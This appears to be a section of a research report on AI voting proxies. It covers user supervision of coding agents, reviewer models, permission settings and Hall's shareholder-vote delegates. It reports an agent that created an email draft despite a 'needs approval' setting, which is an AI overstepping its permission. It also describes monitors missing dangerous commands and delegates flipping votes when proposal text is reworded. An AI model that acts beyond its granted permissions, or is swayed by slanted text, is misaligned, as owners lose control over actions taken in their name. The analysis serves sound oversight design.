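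Owners' behaviour is an unreliable guide to how many errors they will accept. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely they watch an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as on perceived risk and their trust in the agent. If Marta approves twenty guesses in a row late at night, the proxy could infer that she accepts more errors and lower its threshold, when she may only have been tired. Before changing the threshold, the proxy should show her how many fewer questions it would ask and how many more wrong votes to expect, and let her decide.

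## Records from deployed agents and trial delegates

Programmers who use coding agents give approvals much like Marta's late-night ones. These agents edit files and run commands on a user's computer, often after asking permission, and their makers can count how often users approve, refuse or interrupt. There is much less evidence on voting, and it comes mainly from one researcher's trial and a few announced systems.

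### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, including sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they had changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40%.

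Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the rise may occur because users who review every step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. Experienced users may also set harder tasks. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrected something, which would be about 3% of experienced users' turns if the same share holds for them. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive.

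Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons, and the common ones fit the three reasons for asking given at the start of this report. In 35% of stops Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request, so almost half concerned what the user wanted. In 33% it asked for something it lacked, such as test results or login details, and in only 11% it asked for approval.

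Claude asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. Anthropic cautions that it may still ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. The logs also can't show how often Claude failed to ask when it should have, a failing that models showed in DelegationBench.

Some of this won't carry over to voting, because almost every action that matters for a voting proxy is irreversible. A programmer can test code before releasing it, so watching an agent and stepping in works well. Among almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

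### What the logs leave out

A log records that a user clicked "approve", but not whether she read the request. The time she took is a poor measure of whether she read it, because an expert may recognise a safe command at a glance. Errors that nobody notices are also missing from the log, so those sessions look like successes.

The logs also omit people once they stop using the product. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, of whom 200 always approve actions automatically and 800 always check each one. If 500 of the people who check stop using it and everyone else stays, 200 of the remaining 500 approve automatically. The rate has doubled from 20% to 40%, as in Anthropic's data, although nobody has changed their habits.

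Anthropic's published averages can't separate this effect from growing trust. Its experienced users were also unusually active. The study appeared on 18 February 2026 and covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day.

Surveys can ask people what they were thinking, but they also have gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* recruited software practitioners through the researchers' contacts and social media. It asked only 107 of its 115 participants about permissions, after screening out those who hadn't noticed agents asking for permission.

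### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97% and cites this as a sign that many users approve them without reading.

The approval rate alone can't establish that. Let $w$ be the share of proposed actions that are wrong. With $q$ and $r$ as before, for the shares of wrong and right ones that the user rejects, the approval rate is

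$$(1-w)(1-r)+w(1-q).$$

A perfect supervisor and a useless one can have the same approval rate. If 3% of actions are wrong and the user rejects all of those and nothing else, she approves 97%. If she rejects 3% of all requests at random, she also approves 97%, whatever the value of $w$.

A more informative comparison comes from within the same product, where users reject 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, a higher rate than for single commands. So the same people do push back when a question is about what they want and comes at a natural pause. Plans may also be wrong more often than single commands, but the difference is encouraging for a proxy that asks a few substantial questions.

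To measure $q$, someone has to plant errors. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These rates are far below the 60% that Yan's participants managed with everyday errands. If Marta caught 13.6% of wrong guesses and still considered a question one-twentieth as bad as a wrong vote, her threshold would fall from 0.95 to 0.63. If she caught only 5%, it would fall to zero, and the proxy should stop asking. These estimates are probably too pessimistic for an owner deciding on her own votes, because the testers were working in an artificial environment where a bad command could not harm them. But the decline over a session supports spreading questions out.

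Anthropic used the study to justify changing a default. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second model reviews actions instead of the user. That model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. Simon Willison, who writes about AI tools, agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the other 11% would still have gone through.

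Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and a model graded the harm. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions, so it doesn't show the overall rate of harm in either mode.

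Many users had already found ways to avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, and many people had written rules so broad that they allowed almost any command. OpenAI noticed the same habit among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's similar remedy. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within a restricted workspace, or "sandbox", and needed no review. A second agent reviewed the other 720 and approved all but seven. Codex found a safer route for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have meant asking about all 720.

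The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks requests users would allow, but if users approve requests without reading them, agreeing with them is little evidence of safety. In a separate test, it stopped 90.3% of invented cases in which agents exceeded their instructions.

A second model is less useful for Marta. It can recognise a command that deletes a database without knowing much about the user, but to judge whether a vote is wrong, it has to predict Marta's opinion, as the first model already tried to do. Even in programming, the hard part is judging what the user has authorised. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the reviewing model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that the company examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had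 authorised the action. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

### The settings owners get

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of the five let users choose from fixed options, such as "always allow", "needs approval" and "blocked". The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, operated a remote browser and had no permission settings for it.

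Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents tended either to ask frequent questions or to rely on an AI reviewer that the user could barely control. Setting labels could also mislead. With "needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking and explained that it had inferred permission from the request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. A draft does little harm, but an owner who chose that setting would reasonably assume that the agent had done nothing unless it had asked first.

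Only six of the 21 research proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Two others updated their rules based on users' decisions but didn't let users prevent or undo the updates.

Current settings can be sorted by what triggers a question, using the developers' documentation. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, users can write rules that allow particular actions, forbid them or require the agent to ask first, and a rule to ask still applies in auto mode. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex asks when it reaches the edge of its sandbox. Warp's *Agent Permissions* covers an agent for running commands, and Agentpedia, a third-party guide, describes Google's coding tool Antigravity.

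| Setting | What leads to a question | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Most file edits, commands and network use | Fixed list of actions |
| Claude Code, auto mode | A rule to ask, or repeated blocks by the reviewing model | Fixed list, plus a judgement of risk and authorisation |
| Codex, ask for approval | Leaving the workspace or using the internet | Fixed boundary |
| Codex, auto-review | A rejected action with no safer route | Judgement of risk and authorisation |
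| Antigravity, plan review | The agent judges that a plan is worth reviewing | Agent's discretion |
| Warp, "Agent Decides" | The agent is uncertain | Confidence, with no number to adjust |

None of these lets the owner set a threshold for consultation. Warp's option comes closest, since the agent acts when it is confident and asks when it isn't, but the user can only choose between that, "always ask" and "always allow". She can't require 95% confidence for one kind of action and 75% for another. The reviewing models in Claude Code and Codex make graded judgements about danger and authority, so neither would have a reason to stop an agent that is unsure which of two harmless designs its user prefers.

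Fixed lists work for permissions but would work badly for a voting proxy, because every vote is the same kind of action. A rule about voting would make the proxy ask about all 200 of Marta's questions or none.

Recent changes have mostly led agents to ask fewer questions. Claude Code's auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask for clarification, according to Anthropic's documentation, so February's figures on how often it asks describe an older default. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* reports that OpenAI has withdrawn a stricter setting, under which Codex had to ask before running anything other than read operations known to be safe. Programmers who can undo most mistakes may welcome fewer questions, but the same default would be a poor starting point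 for a proxy that votes.

### A trial with shareholder votes

Andrew Hall, a political scientist, built two AI delegates for shareholder votes and describes them in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. For the first, he worked with Claude Opus 4.5 to write down his views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a distrust of concentrated power. He then chose a hard case, a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems. The delegate recommended voting no, for the same reasons Hall would have given.

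This is one correct guess on a yes-or-no question, and a random guess would be right half the time. The matching reasons make it somewhat stronger evidence. But Hall doesn't report writing down his own vote first, so the delegate's argument may have influenced his judgement of it.

The second delegate used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to imitate ISS, one of the two dominant firms advising large investors on shareholder votes. Hall gave it ISS's principles and 35 real proposals, and with the right instructions it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of them. If it disagreed on three of the 35, the exact bound used earlier for Marta's record allows a true disagreement rate of up to 21%. Small changes to the instructions noticeably shifted the agreement rate. If Hall chose the best wording using the same 35 proposals, the rate would probably be lower on new ones.

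ISS is also easier to imitate than a person because it applies written principles to similar proposals every year. The result shows that a model can follow a stated policy, which is consistent with the high benchmark scores on written rules. It is weaker evidence that a model can predict the decisions of an owner who has never stated her policy.

Hall then altered the text of some proposals. His personal delegate reversed its recommendation on a proposal to Microsoft, and the ISS delegate did the same on one to Disney. The ISS delegate was harder to sway than a model without ISS's principles, so detailed instructions seem to offer some protection. Hall still concluded that he would not let his delegate vote unsupervised.

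### Why a threshold doesn't stop manipulation

A threshold protects the owner only when the proxy detects that it may be wrong. Its confidence depends on the text it reads, so whoever writes the text can influence both the guess and the confidence. Suppose Marta's proxy reads an honest description of a bond measure and predicts with 96% confidence that she would vote no, but after reading an altered description, it predicts with the same confidence that she would vote yes. With a threshold of 0.95, it votes without asking her in both cases. A threshold of 0.99 would make it ask, but it would also ask about the 100 questions on which it is 98% confident and almost always right.

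Hall didn't report how confident his delegates were, so nobody knows whether a confidence threshold would have caught the reversals he found. An earlier test on honest questions wouldn't show this either, because a campaign can keep rewriting a measure until the common models give answers in its favour.

Newer models may be harder to fool. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newer models through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. The same attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. But these attacks tried to cause harmful actions such as stealing data. A slanted description that makes a measure sound like something Marta supports contains no instruction to detect and no request for a forbidden action.

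The proxy needs a reason to ask that doesn't depend on its confidence. Hall suggests warning users when small changes in wording reverse a recommendation. A proxy could read the campaign's description and a neutral summary, and check with Marta when the two lead it to different votes. This would miss an alteration that also affected the summary. Another option is a reviewer like Anthropic's, which sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but none of the outside material the agent has read. However, a reviewer can't judge a vote without knowing what the measure does, so it would need a description from a source the campaigns don't control.

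### Announced systems and shared errors

Hall built his delegates after reports that the bank JPMorgan would replace outside advisers with an AI system called Proxy IQ for voting on $7 trillion of clients' assets. He writes that the bank had given no details of the system, and he cites no vote it had cast and describes no procedure for asking clients when it is unsure. Proxy IQ would differ from Marta's proxy because an asset manager would choose the principles it applies to many people's shares.

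*I Built Myself an AI Delegate* also mentions that NEAR, a blockchain project, is building AI delegates for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). DAOs are online organisations whose members vote, often many times a month, on matters such as how to spend shared funds. Hall gives no results for these delegates. Both projects show that organisations want delegated voting, but neither yet provides evidence of how well a proxy represents its owner.

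If such systems spread, many owners will probably rely on the same few models. Let each of $N$ proxies vote wrongly with probability $e$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two proxies' errors on the same question. The share of wrong votes then varies from question to question with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{e(1-e)\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)}.$$

With 10,000 proxies and an error rate of 10%, the standard deviation of the share of wrong votes on a question is 0.3 percentage points if the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.1, it is 9.5 points, and adding more proxies hardly reduces it. If all the proxies always err together, it is 30 points. Each owner's record shows one wrong vote in ten in all three cases, but in the last case every proxy is wrong on the same tenth of the questions.

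A few advisers already influence many votes. ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of their market, and Hall cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might shift a vote by 20 percentage points. If three or four AI systems replaced them, proposers could still have only a few systems to persuade. Proposers could also easily test thousands of wordings on a model in private, which nobody can do with a human adviser.

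One advantage of shared errors is that owners can detect them together. Suppose a provider asks a random 1% of 10,000 owners for their own answer before each vote, without showing them their proxy's guess. At the usual error rate, about ten of the 100 owners will disagree with their proxy. If manipulated text has made half of all the proxies guess wrong, about 50 will disagree, and the provider can stop the silent votes on that measure and ask everyone. Over 200 questions, each owner would answer about two extra, compared with the 59 audits she would need to check her proxy alone. The method fails if the same text also misleads the owners, and it relies on the provider to report a problem that its own model may have caused.
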